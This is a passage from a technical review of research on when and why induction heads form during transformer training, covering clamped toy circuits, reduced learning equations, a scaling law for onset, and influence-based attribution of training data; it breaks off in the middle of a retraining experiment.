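The three subcircuits also help explain why the phase change comes later on some data. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters in one set of experiments and the number of labels in another. Both changes delayed the drop in loss, but for different reasons, which the overall loss curves do not show.

Clamping separates matching from copying. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels made copying much harder to learn and didn't slow matching. This makes sense, since a head needs a more precise match to tell more characters apart and has more outputs to get right when there are more labels. When the team supplied only the first layer and let matching and copying develop together, both changes delayed learning, so their effects could no longer be told apart. The effects held for most random initialisations,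 although in some ordinary runs a network with 15 labels learned as quickly as one with 10.

The team suggest that a larger vocabulary, while packing more text into each context, may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They did not test this on text. They also suggest that researchers could use short clamped runs to predict how a change in the data will shift the phase change, because each subcircuit learns much faster alone than the full network does.

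### Redundant heads

Eight second-layer heads acquired induction strength, though one is enough for the task. Singh and colleagues first studied them by switching off one head at a time in the trained network. Removing head 3 still left accuracy at about 98 percent, and removing any other head had almost no effect. On its own, this result would suggest that the other seven heads do nothing.

The team then did the reverse and switched off all but one of the second-layer heads. Head 3 alone reached 98 percent, head 2 reached 75 percent and head 5 reached 65 percent. The seven heads other than head 3 together reached about 98 percent, so they can make up for its loss. The heads' contributions are additive, and the network has more capacity than it needs.

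The first layer has the same redundancy. Three of its heads attend to the previous token. When the team kept only one first-layer head and one second-layer head, each of these three was enough to raise accuracy with at least one of the strongest induction heads above the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two labels. Removing the three one at a time hides this redundancy, because it suggests that only one matters. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads can be many-to-many.

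The other five first-layer heads help the second layer copy labels but hardly affect where it attends. When the team switched them off but preserved the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34 percent. When they instead preserved the values that the second layer reads, accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The three previous-token heads showed the opposite pattern, with 99.85 percent accuracy when the team preserved the attention patterns and 70 percent when they preserved the values. The five heads' role in copying is missing from the simple two-head circuit, and it may explain why learning slowed severely when the team forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token.

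Extra heads also speed up training. The team trained the network from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active. Every version learned the task, but the drop came later than with all eight heads. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may be why it became the strongest in the full network. The order of the others is harder to explain. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone, so its progress must depend on which other heads are present.

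Later heads may form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 on its own gives the wrong answer on 1,553 of the training sequences. Head 5 gets 56 percent of these right, against 65 percent of the full set, which suggests that they are simply harder sequences. But when Singh and colleagues gave each head perfect attention and looked only at copying, heads 1 and 5 made almost no errors on the two labels that head 3 copied worst. The researchers leave the question open.

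### Nineteen quantities, three of which form the circuit

Clamping identifies the parts that interact, but it does not derive their behaviour from the training rule. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) does so for a simplified transformer. The task is similar. The model sees a list of N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. The model has two attention layers with one head each. It appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so information from different layers never overlaps, which removes much of the routing problem.

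A version of the model with vectors of length 32 has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all of them at every moment of training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average gradient over every possible sequence, and that rotating all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors, does not change the distribution of the data. Such data have no special direction, so the average gradient has none either. Each block of the weight matrices must therefore be either zero or a combination of a few fixed patterns, and the 19 numbers are the amounts of these patterns. The weights have this form when they start at zero, and each update preserves it. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model on random samples instead, the final weights had the same structure.

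Only three of the 19 numbers become large:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches.
- γ makes the model output the label it has attended to.

These three parts correspond closely to Singh and colleagues' previous-token layer, matching and copying. One team found them by intervening in networks with eight heads per layer and the other by working out how a much simpler network has to learn, so the agreement is informative. But both teams used tasks in which the model has to look up a new pairing in the context, so the agreement covers only such tasks.

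Muşat and colleagues then retrained the model, allowing only these three numbers to change. The loss curve looked much the same, and the circuit formed slightly earlier. In this setting, the other 16 numbers did not need to change for the induction head to form.

With only three numbers left, the team could work out how long each takes to emerge, defined as passing ½. They found that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, the number of pairs in the context, while the times for β and α, and so for the whole circuit, grow as N². Once N is reasonably large, doubling it should make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

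The order arises because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of everything it can see. That average contains a little of the correct label, so the model can lower its loss slightly by learning to output it, and γ grows. With 16 pairs, the loss falls only from 1 to 0.97. The second layer can then lower the loss further by attending to the correct label. But the untrained first layer gives each label only a faint mark of its item, and the label's share of the average is also small. These two weak signals multiply, which produces the N². Once β and γ have grown, the gradient on α becomes strong.

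With 16 pairs, their equations give about 11 units of training time for γ to reach ½, 260 for β and 450 for α. When α and β are both at ½, the final item still gives the correct label only 3.2 percent of its attention, barely more than the 3.1 percent it would get from an even spread. These times therefore mark when the three parts start to develop, and the task is solved only later.

In the product model, three factors that start at exactly zero stay there. The weights in this account also start at zero, but γ can begin to grow alone, and the others follow in a fixed order. Singh and colleagues' network may have gone through a similar first stage. During its plateau it gave the two labels in the prompt equal probability, which is what averaging over them would produce. The match is not exact, since the network's first-layer heads were then contributing directly to the prediction, and a formula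 for long contexts is of little use for sequences with only two pairs.

The three results are compatible. The product model explains why parts that depend on each other can improve without visibly lowering the loss, then lower it all at once. The equations for the simplified transformer show that these parts need not improve together. The dependence on N² also links the timing to the text, because a long context dilutes the signal for learning the circuit. Muşat and colleagues suggest that, because words in natural text repeat in clusters, the effective context may be shorter and the circuit may form earlier.

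### Which of several possible circuits forms

A two-layer model with one head per layer can build its induction circuit in only one way. Larger models can build it in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest such case, a model with three layers and one head per layer. The previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

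The 2026 paper generalises the earlier reduction to many tasks that require looking something up in the context. For the three-layer model, Musat and colleagues kept only the seven quantities that make up the three possible circuits, and undid any change to the rest after each update. They trained several thousand models, varying the starting strength of two of these quantities and starting the other five at zero. The two they varied were the second layer's tendency to match against marks written by layer 1 and the third layer's tendency to match against marks written by layer 2. To decide which circuit had formed, they kept one circuit at a time in the finished model and checked which gave the lowest loss.

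Whether a circuit forms can depend on the initial strength of parts it does not use, as well as its own. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to form when the third layer's matching, one of its own parts, starts out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a strong start for the second layer's matching, which it does not use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a strong start both for its own matching and for the third layer's, which belongs to a different circuit.

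The researchers' explanation is based on which circuits can share parts. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so progress on one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both. It uses layer 2 to write previous-token marks, but the circuit in layers 1 and 2 uses layer 2 for matching. It also uses layer 3 to match against marks from layer 2, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 uses layer 3 to match against marks from layer 1. On a map of starting strengths, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with the other two, so a small change near them can switch which circuit forms. The boundary between the two cooperating circuits is blurred. The explanation may also account for the odd requirement of the circuit in layers 1 and 2. A strong start for layer 3's matching encourages the circuit in layers 2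 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3, leaving the one in layers 1 and 2 with less competition. The training curves of 12 example runs appear to fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it with a separate intervention.

Similarly, Head 1's speed in isolation in Singh and colleagues' network did not predict when it would form alongside the others. In both cases, how soon a part forms, or whether it forms at all, depends on the other parts developing at the same time. The three-layer experiment is much more restricted, however, because it varied only two starting strengths, while an ordinary network begins with random values everywhere. Musat and colleagues prove that a model whose weights start inside their reduced space stays there, but they have only seen in experiments that a model with an ordinary random start moves towards this space.

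## How the statistics of text decide when induction heads form

The small-transformer experiments explain why an induction circuit appears all at once, but their tasks always put the answer in the context, and ordinary text often doesn't. Many words occur only once in a passage, others come back with a different word after them, and a model can predict a good deal from what it has stored in its weights. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on web text. They varied how much text went into each weight update and how often pairs of tokens repeated, and recorded whether and how soon induction heads formed.

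### Earlier experiments with images

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how training data lead a model to use its context. Their models classified images using a few image-label pairs in the prompt. A model can classify an image correctly by learning from the pairs (in-context learning), or it can ignore them and use what training stored in its weights (in-weights learning).

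According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, models relied more on the context and less on their weights when similar items came in clusters (burstiness), when images within a class varied, and when class membership was not fixed. Changing class membership works like redrawing the labels in Singh and colleagues' task. The only change that produced strong in-context and in-weights learning together was a Zipfian distribution of labels, in which a label's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies are in natural language.

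In Chan's experiments, each sequence was either bursty or not. Reddy (2024) varied burstiness continuously in a similar classification task, and Zucchet and colleagues (2025) varied repetition in a task where the model recalls an item from earlier in the sequence. All of these tasks are designed to reward looking something up, so they don't show why a model that only has to predict the next token of ordinary text would build induction heads.

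In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) explain that if each token depends only on the one before it, according to a fixed table of probabilities, the sequences often lack consistent repeated patterns, and induction heads do not emerge. They therefore add trigger tokens to their training data, each always followed by the same token. Their examples from real text are "Avada", usually followed by "Kedavra" in writing about Harry Potter, and "neural", followed by "network" in writing about machine learning. This leaves open how much repetition a model needs and how consistent it has to be.

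### A billion tokens of web text

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on one billion tokens of English web pages. Most had two layers of eight heads and 50 million weights. Others had 12 layers and 125 million weights, or 24 layers and 350 million. The team saved 30 checkpoints per model: two in the first half million tokens, then one every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that.

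Each weight update uses a batch of B sequences of C tokens each, where C is the context size. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, an update covers 16,384 tokens, so a billion tokens allow about 61,000 updates. The team varied B from 4 to 512 with C fixed at 1,024, and C from 4 to 2,048 with B fixed at 16.

Researchers dated the formation of induction heads by plotting the highest prefix-matching score of any head against the number of training updates and fitting three straight segments to the curve. The score stays near zero, rises steeply, then levels off. They took the bend where the rise begins as the onset, and the slope of the rise as a measure of how quickly the heads strengthen.

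With larger batches, induction heads began to form after fewer updates, but there was no consistent effect on how steeply they rose. Larger contexts brought the onset forward and also made the rise steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The raw scores in these runs could be misleading, because a head with only four tokens to choose from can put much of its attention on the right one by luck. The team simulated heads that distribute their attention at random and found that, with four tokens, a score would have to reach 0.72 to be significant at the 1 percent level.

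When the team counted tokens instead of updates, the order reversed, and smaller batches and contexts led to an earlier onset. Adding text to each update therefore reduces the number of updates needed, but less than proportionally.

### A law for the onset

Aoyama and colleagues summarised these results in a formula. They fitted it to 35 models, including six from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from early in training. The Pythia models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and all used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. The number of updates U before the onset is

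U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives the number of tokens:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the two powers are about 5.7 and 13.9. Multiplying them by 574,000 gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size would raise the tokens by 55 percent and cut the updates by 23 percent. Doubling the context size would raise the tokens by 30 percent and cut the updates by 35 percent.

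The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at r = .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the same factor, B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million tokens across the models. Even a rule that assumed a fixed number of updates would correlate well with the data. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. The formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance, depending on which models they held out.

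Model size made no measurable difference. When the team added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Within that interval, a model ten times larger could start forming induction heads after anywhere from 26 percent fewer to 33 percent more updates, but the best estimate is almost no change. Extra heads sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' tiny network, but here models with 16 and 384 heads follow the same formula. Pythia's checkpoints are about a factor of two apart near the onset, so small differences between its six sizes could go unnoticed.

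The team repeated six of the configurations with two more random seeds. The onset varied little between seeds, but refitting the formula to these runs changed U's batch-size exponent from −0.37 to −0.47 and its context-size exponent from −0.62 to −0.59. The reported averages appear to be base-10 logarithms. If so, the onset at B = 16 and C = 1,024 came after about 3,200 updates, compared with 2,800 from the formula.

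Read the same way, these averages also suggest that the benefit of longer contexts and larger batches shrinks faster than the formula implies. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates needed by about 11 percent, rather than the predicted 35 percent. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by about 16 percent, rather than the predicted 40 percent.

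In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads may even have started forming later at the longest context lengths. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context helps by putting more tokens into each update and more repeated pairs into each sequence, but also makes the right token harder to find. Once the first two effects level off, the third could dominate. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, where longer contexts delayed learning, and Muşat and colleagues' equations, where the delay grows with the square of the number of pairs. Aoyama and colleagues regard the explanation as plausible but untested. If it is right, the formula holds only for contexts that are not too long.

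The formula also has no term for the learning rate. The team trained every model with the same peak rate and schedule, so these runs can't show how much the rate matters.

Earlier formation of induction heads does not always produce a better final model. As the batch size grew from 4 to 64, the heads formed earlier and the final loss on unseen text fell. Beyond 64 the final loss rose again, and beyond 128 the onset barely moved. All the models trained on the same billion tokens, so those with larger batches had fewer updates in which to learn everything besides induction heads.

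### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs as well as more tokens, so the experiments on context size can't separate their effects. The team therefore fixed the context at 64 tokens, cut the web text into pieces of that length, and selected pieces so that a chosen share of them contained at least one repeated pair. They didn't edit the text because that would have broken its syntax.

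Induction heads strengthened faster and reached higher scores when more of the pieces contained a repeat, and none formed when only 30 percent did. The onset did not change significantly, and the team concludes that repetition affects how fast the heads strengthen, while the number of tokens per update determines when they start to form. The evidence for the effect on speed is good, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For the onset, the correlation was −0.64, which suggests an earlier start with more repetition, and a handful of runs is too few to rule out a modest effect.

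Counting the pieces with a repeat is a crude measure because one piece may have a single repeated pair and another ten. Aoyama and colleagues replaced it with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the ten tokens "Anna Berg met Tom . Anna Berg called Tom .", the second "Anna", "Berg", "Tom" and full stop are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. "Berg" follows "Anna" both times, and a full stop follows "Tom" both times. But "met" follows the first "Berg" and "called" follows the second, and nothing follows the last full stop. The reliability is 2/4, or 0.5. The product of frequency and reliability, 0.2, is the share of positions that complete a repeated pair.

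Chan and colleagues' burstiness combines frequency and reliability. If one image-label pair appears twice in a sequence of four pairs, two of the eight items are repeats, and the repeated image is followed by the same label as before. Both frequency and reliability are therefore higher than in a sequence of four different pairs.

To control the frequency and reliability of repeats exactly, the team generated artificial text. They counted how often each token followed another in the web pages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. The first half of each sequence had no repeats, and the second half had repeats with the chosen frequency and reliability. The team trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Vocabulary size can shift when induction heads form, as the number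 of labels did in Singh and colleagues' toy task, so the team looked only at whether the heads formed.

The models fall into two groups with a fairly clear boundary between them. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with the curve

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Along this curve, the best head's fitted prefix-matching score is one half. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 0.89 when 1 percent of tokens are repeats, about 0.37 at 10 percent, and about 0.16 at 90 percent.

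The score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although 9 percent of positions complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because an induction head copies whatever followed the current token last time. In the first text it rarely has a chance to copy but is nearly always right when it does, whereas in the second it has frequent chances and is wrong nine times out of ten.

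Real web text doesn't fit the boundary well. In 64-token pieces of the team's web pages, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability only 0.07. At that frequency the boundary requires a reliability above 0.2, even after allowing for the generator putting repeats only in the second half. Yet models trained on this text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. The definition of the boundary may explain part of the gap, since these heads may have been weak. Clustering may also explain part of it. Reliability has a standard deviation of 0.09 across pieces, which is larger than its average, so some pieces must be far more repetitive than others, while the generator applied the same rates everywhere. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform rates imitate language well. The boundary is therefore good evidence that frequency and reliability both matter, but it isn't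 a threshold to apply to a real corpus.

Both quantities also depend on the corpus and on how the tokenizer splits words. With GPT-2's tokenizer, 64-token pieces of the Pile, which includes more than web pages, have an average frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary breaks more words into fragments, and the fragments of a recurring word repeat in the same order. On the same web pages, reliability is 0.09 with a tokenizer of about 32,000 entries and 0.06 with one of about 128,000. The team did not train models on these other corpora or tokenizations, so the effect on induction heads is a reasonable guess. These averages also don't show which documents teach a model to form the heads.

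### Categories and common words

The artificial text still inherited its habits from real web pages. In a last set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues built the table of which token follows which from nothing, so that they could give it some properties of language and leave out others. They varied three of them:

- **Local dependency:** the current token affects which token comes next.
- **Categoriality:** the vocabulary falls into groups whose members tend to have similar successors, much as nouns and verbs do.
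- **Marginal distribution:** how common each token is overall, which could be uniform, bell-shaped (Gaussian) or Zipfian.

A table without local dependency can't have separate categories, because every token in it has the same successors. This left nine combinations, and the team trained a model on each at several levels of frequency and reliability.

With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, none of the nine tables produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, every table with local dependency produced them, regardless of its categories or marginal distribution. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, heads formed only for the table with both categories and a Zipfian distribution. Neither property is needed when repetition is plentiful, but both can determine whether heads form when it is scarce. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a skewed distribution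 matters, although the evidence here comes from a single point on the grid.

Models trained on tables without local dependency formed no induction heads by the prefix-matching score, even at 0.9 and 0.9. The team is cautious about this result because other measures gave a different picture. In some of these models, a head raised the logit of the correct token and the model completed repeated sequences well, although no head attended to the expected place. The team notes that the generator forces repeats into the text, so its tokens depend on one another even when the underlying table has no dependency. It is unclear why the attention score stays low in these models, but they may have learned another way to do induction.

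### Why published dates differ

Published dates for the formation of induction heads range from 64 million to 5 billion training tokens. The earliest comes from Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), who studied why language models' predictions match human reading times best early in training and then often match them less well. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, they found that this peak usually falls close to the point at which specialised heads appear. They dated the heads to 64 million tokens in two-layer models with a batch size of 4, and to 2 billion in Pythia models. They noticed that batch size shifted the date but left the exact relationship for later work.

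Most of the difference between these two dates comes from update size. For a batch of 4 and a context of 1,024, the formula puts the onset at 19 million tokens. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, it gives about 820 million, roughly 43 times as many. The published dates differ by a factor of 31. Pythia was among the models the team used to fit the formula, so this is not an independent test.

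Both published dates are also two to three times later than the onset, because Aoyama and Wilcox used the first saved checkpoint at which the best head's prefix-matching score exceeded a threshold. By then the score has already begun to rise, and it could have crossed the threshold at any point since the previous checkpoint, which was at 32 million tokens for the two-layer models.

| Models | Tokens per update | Reported date | What the date marks | Onset from the formula |
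|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, Aoyama and Wilcox | 4 × 1,024 | 64 million | First checkpoint above a threshold | 19 million |
| Two-layer, Aoyama and colleagues | 16 × 1,024 | About 53 million | Onset, average of three runs | 46 million |
| Pythia, Aoyama and Wilcox | 1,024 × 2,048 | 2 billion | First checkpoint above a threshold | 820 million |
| Small models, Olsson and colleagues | About 1 million | 2.5 to 5 billion | Window of the whole phase change | – |

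The choice of measure can shift the date just as much. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted their formula to the accuracy with which a model completes a repeated random sequence. At B = 16 and C = 1,024, accuracy starts to rise only after about 150 million tokens, more than three times as late as the attention pattern. Accuracy changes only when the correct token becomes the model's top prediction, so it stays at zero even if the model moves that token from last place among 50,257 to second. The correct token's average rank starts to improve at about 56 million tokens, close to the onset of the attention pattern.

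Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the rate at which the in-context learning score changes, so it covers the whole transition. Their small models also processed about a million tokens per update, some 60 times as many as a model with B = 16 and C = 1,024, so their induction heads should form later, measured in tokens. The rising learning rate early in those runs may also have had an effect that the formula can't capture.

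The order in which the models formed induction heads is different when training is measured in updates instead of tokens. The two-layer models formed them after the least text, 64 million tokens, but needed the most updates, about 15,600. Pythia's 2 billion tokens correspond to about 1,000 updates, and Olsson and colleagues' window to roughly 2,500 to 5,000.

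## Tracing induction heads to particular training documents

Frequency and reliability describe a corpus as a whole, so they don't show whether induction heads come from a few very repetitive documents or from a little repetition in almost all of them. Chen and colleagues adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate how much each piece of training text strengthened a single head. They then trained the model again with the highest-scoring pieces removed or repeated.

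### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for each example, which is impractical with a million examples. The influence function avoids the retraining with a calculation at the trained model's weights. Statisticians developed the idea for linear regression in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

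Let R(θ) be the average training loss of a model with weights θ, and suppose that training has reached the minimum, θ̂. Now add a small amount ε of the loss L on one example z. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the slope of the new total is zero:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. Close to the old minimum, the first term is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the loss curves in every direction. The weights therefore move by approximately

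θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this movement by the slope of some property f of the model gives the change in f. Per unit of ε, that change is the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose a model has a single weight, the curvature is 2, and the slope of the loss on z is −4, so a larger weight would predict z better. An extra ε of 0.01 moves the weight up by 0.01 × 4 / 2 = 0.02. If f rises by 3 for each unit of weight, it rises by 0.06, so the influence is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. Influence is positive when the change that helps the model predict z also raises f. It shrinks as the curvature grows, because moving the weight then raises the loss on the rest of the data more.

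The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. A network in the middle of training meets neither condition. The formula also does not account for the order in which the model saw its examples. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a proxy and rely on retraining to test them.

### Scoring text for a single head

In many applications, f is the model's loss on a test example, and the calculation covers all the weights. Chen and colleagues changed both. They call the result mechanistic data attribution:

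I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇f

Here the gradients and Ĥ cover only the weights of one head, and f is a test of that head's function.

- −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on the sample z pushes the head's weights.
- ∇f is the direction in which the head's weights would have to move for the head to do its job better.
- Ĥ⁻¹, an approximation to the inverse Hessian, rescales the comparison to allow for curvature.

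A sample therefore scores highly if training on it would push this particular head towards better induction.

For induction heads, the test uses repeated blocks of random tokens. Wherever the current token has occurred before, the team finds the token that followed its most recent occurrence and measures how much the head's own output raises that token's logit. They sum this over all such positions and average over many sequences. The test covers copying as well as attention, and when the team replaced it with a test of prefix matching alone, the samples it picked out had less effect on the head. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that copying is a separate part of the circuit that the model also has to learn.

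The Hessian has to be approximated because it has one entry for every pair of weights. A single head in the 160-million-weight model has about 197,000 weights, so its Hessian would have about 39 billion entries. The team used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian from two much smaller tables. One shows how the inputs to a weight matrix vary together, and the other shows how the gradients at its output vary together.

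Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head in a later layer, but this doesn't count towards the induction head's score. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because following effects along the whole path would mix together how the two heads formed. They scored previous-token heads separately, by measuring attention to the preceding token.

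### Deleting and duplicating the top samples

The team retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, because the published checkpoints were too far apart to show the heads forming. They kept the original settings and data order. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so for each model they scored every sample in a window of training around the time the head formed. A sample is a stretch of 2,048 tokens rather than a whole document.

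| Model | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Top samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 deleted, 100,000 duplicated |

In the deletion runs, the team masked the gradients of the top samples so the model never learned from them. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies shortly before or during the head's formation. In both cases, they changed about a tenth of the samples in the window, or 12 percent when duplicating for the largest model. A hundred thousand extra samples make about 98 additional batches, so duplication adds a substantial amount of repetitive text.

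Deleting the chosen samples delayed or weakened the rise in the head's prefix-matching score, and duplicating them brought it forward. Deleting the same number of random samples made almost no difference, and inserting random samples did not speed up formation in the same way, so the amount of text alone does not explain the change. Deleting or duplicating samples chosen for a previous-token head had the same effects on that head.

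The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not whether it helps the model predict the right token. To test whether the head helps in the 14-million model, the team gave the model sequences in which a random pattern A B C appears and A B later returns, then switched off the head and measured how far the logit of C fell. Under every intervention, this measure rose and fell with the prefix-matching score.

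The windows are also relevant to Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size makes no measurable difference to the onset. Chen and colleagues ended each window roughly where the head became strong, which was near step 2,000 in the smallest model and step 800 in the largest. Aoyama and colleagues' formula dates the start of the rise rather than its end, and the smallest Pythia model it covers had 70 million weights, so size may still matter in smaller models.

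### What the influential samples contain

Most people would consider the top samples poor training text. In all of them, a sequence of tokens appears and later repeats, often after a long gap. One is a settings file in XML, a markup format, with a long and nearly identical block of code for each colour. Others include a page of LaTeX (the notation for typesetting mathematics), a short computer program, and a university database that repeats the same long web query in several entries. Another is the letters "Aczg" over and over.

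The top 10 percent of samples with positive scores account for up to half of the total positive influence. When they account for half, a sample in that group has, on average, nine times the influence of one in the rest.

The same samples matter for different induction heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top samples for three induction heads overlapped strongly, and much less with the top samples for three other heads. Deleting or duplicating the samples chosen for one induction head also changed the strength of the others. The effects were less consistent in the 160-million-parameter model, where some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one lost 0.26 of its prefix-matching score. The team suspects that larger models can redistribute the job among redundant heads.

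Repeated pairs alone do not explain the scores. As a control, Chen and colleagues inserted text that was not chosen by influence but had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top samples and matched them on other properties, such as domain. The top samples still had a stronger effect. This complements Aoyama and colleagues' measures of frequency and reliability by suggesting that something else about the samples matters too, perhaps how the repeats are arranged. Chen and colleagues did not identify what it is.

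To find out whether the wording of the samples mattered, the team had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract templates from the 14-million model's top 2,000 samples. It then wrote programs that generate new text from about 900 of these templates. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. Templates from the 160-million model's own top samples raised its score by less than 3 percent. The effect therefore doesn't depend on particular documents, since text with the right structure can replace them.

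### A rate rather than a source

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, deleting the top samples delayed the induction head but did not prevent it. Models with deleted samples and models with duplicated samples eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores, so the other 90 percent of the text was enough to build the head. These results support a weaker claim than the one Chen and colleagues make, that the top samples are necessary for the circuit to develop.

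The team divided the window into 100-step intervals and found that influential samples occurred at an even rate throughout, although the head strengthened abruptly. A burst of unusual text therefore did not set off the phase change either. They then replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14-million-parameter model's training with top samples from other stages. Samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 all worked better than random replacements.

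In one run, the team masked a random 95 percent of the samples, and the head still grew noticeably stronger. This shows that no particular sample is needed, but not that a head can form without influential samples, because the remaining 5 percent contained the usual mixture of repetitive and ordinary text. Each update still drew on about 51 samples, more than the 16 that were enough for the small models of Aoyama and colleagues.

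Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence accumulates steadily during training until the circuit appears, and that influential samples make it appear sooner. This fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which steady growth in several factors looks like a sudden jump when they are multiplied together. The repetitive samples would then speed up that growth. It would therefore be a mistake to search the corpus for the documents that taught the model induction, because many different sets of documents could have done it.

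### Influence that changes during training

The even spread of influential samples might suggest that a given sample matters equally at any time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that it does not. They object to the classical formula because a neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse: the loss is flat in many directions. They use a Bayesian version instead. From a checkpoint, they take many small, noisy training steps that stay near the original weights, and record the loss on each token at every step. The influence of token i on token j is then

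influence = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

where Cov is the covariance between the two losses over these nearby weight settings. If they rise and fall together, the influence is negative, which here means that learning one token helps with the other. The calculation needs no inverse and works at any checkpoint.

Their theory also predicts when influence should change. Suppose that, during a transition, the model could be in either of two states, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance then includes a term

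p(1 − p) × (change in ℓ_i between states) × (change in ℓ_j between states)

If both losses differ by 2 nats between the states, this term is 0.36 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. It disappears once the model has settled in either state. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for tokens whose losses differ most between the two states. It can also change sign, because two tokens may be related differently in each state. The argument treats training as Bayesian updating, and Lee and colleagues regard the gap between that idealisation and real training as their main theoretical problem.

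They saw influence change sign most clearly in a very small network that learns the features of eight living things. At first, learning about a dog improves the network's predictions for a sparrow, because both are animals and the network is still learning to separate animals from plants. Later, when it is learning to separate mammals from birds, learning about the dog makes those predictions worse. Removing the dog from training confirmed the pattern. In the Pythia model with 14 million weights, the influence between opening and closing brackets also changed sign.

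For induction, the team found that influence peaked rather than changing sign. They trained their own copy of the 14-million model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and at each checkpoint measured the influence between repeated tokens in different random sequences. The sequences had no tokens in common, so induction was the only thing the repeated tokens shared. This influence rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off, while the influence between unrepeated tokens barely changed. The induction heads' scores began to rise slightly before the influence did, so the peak is a sign of the transition but doesn't give early warning of it.

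The strongest evidence comes from retraining a transformer with 3 million weights several times, from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. In each run, the team quadrupled the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair, but only for 500 steps. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

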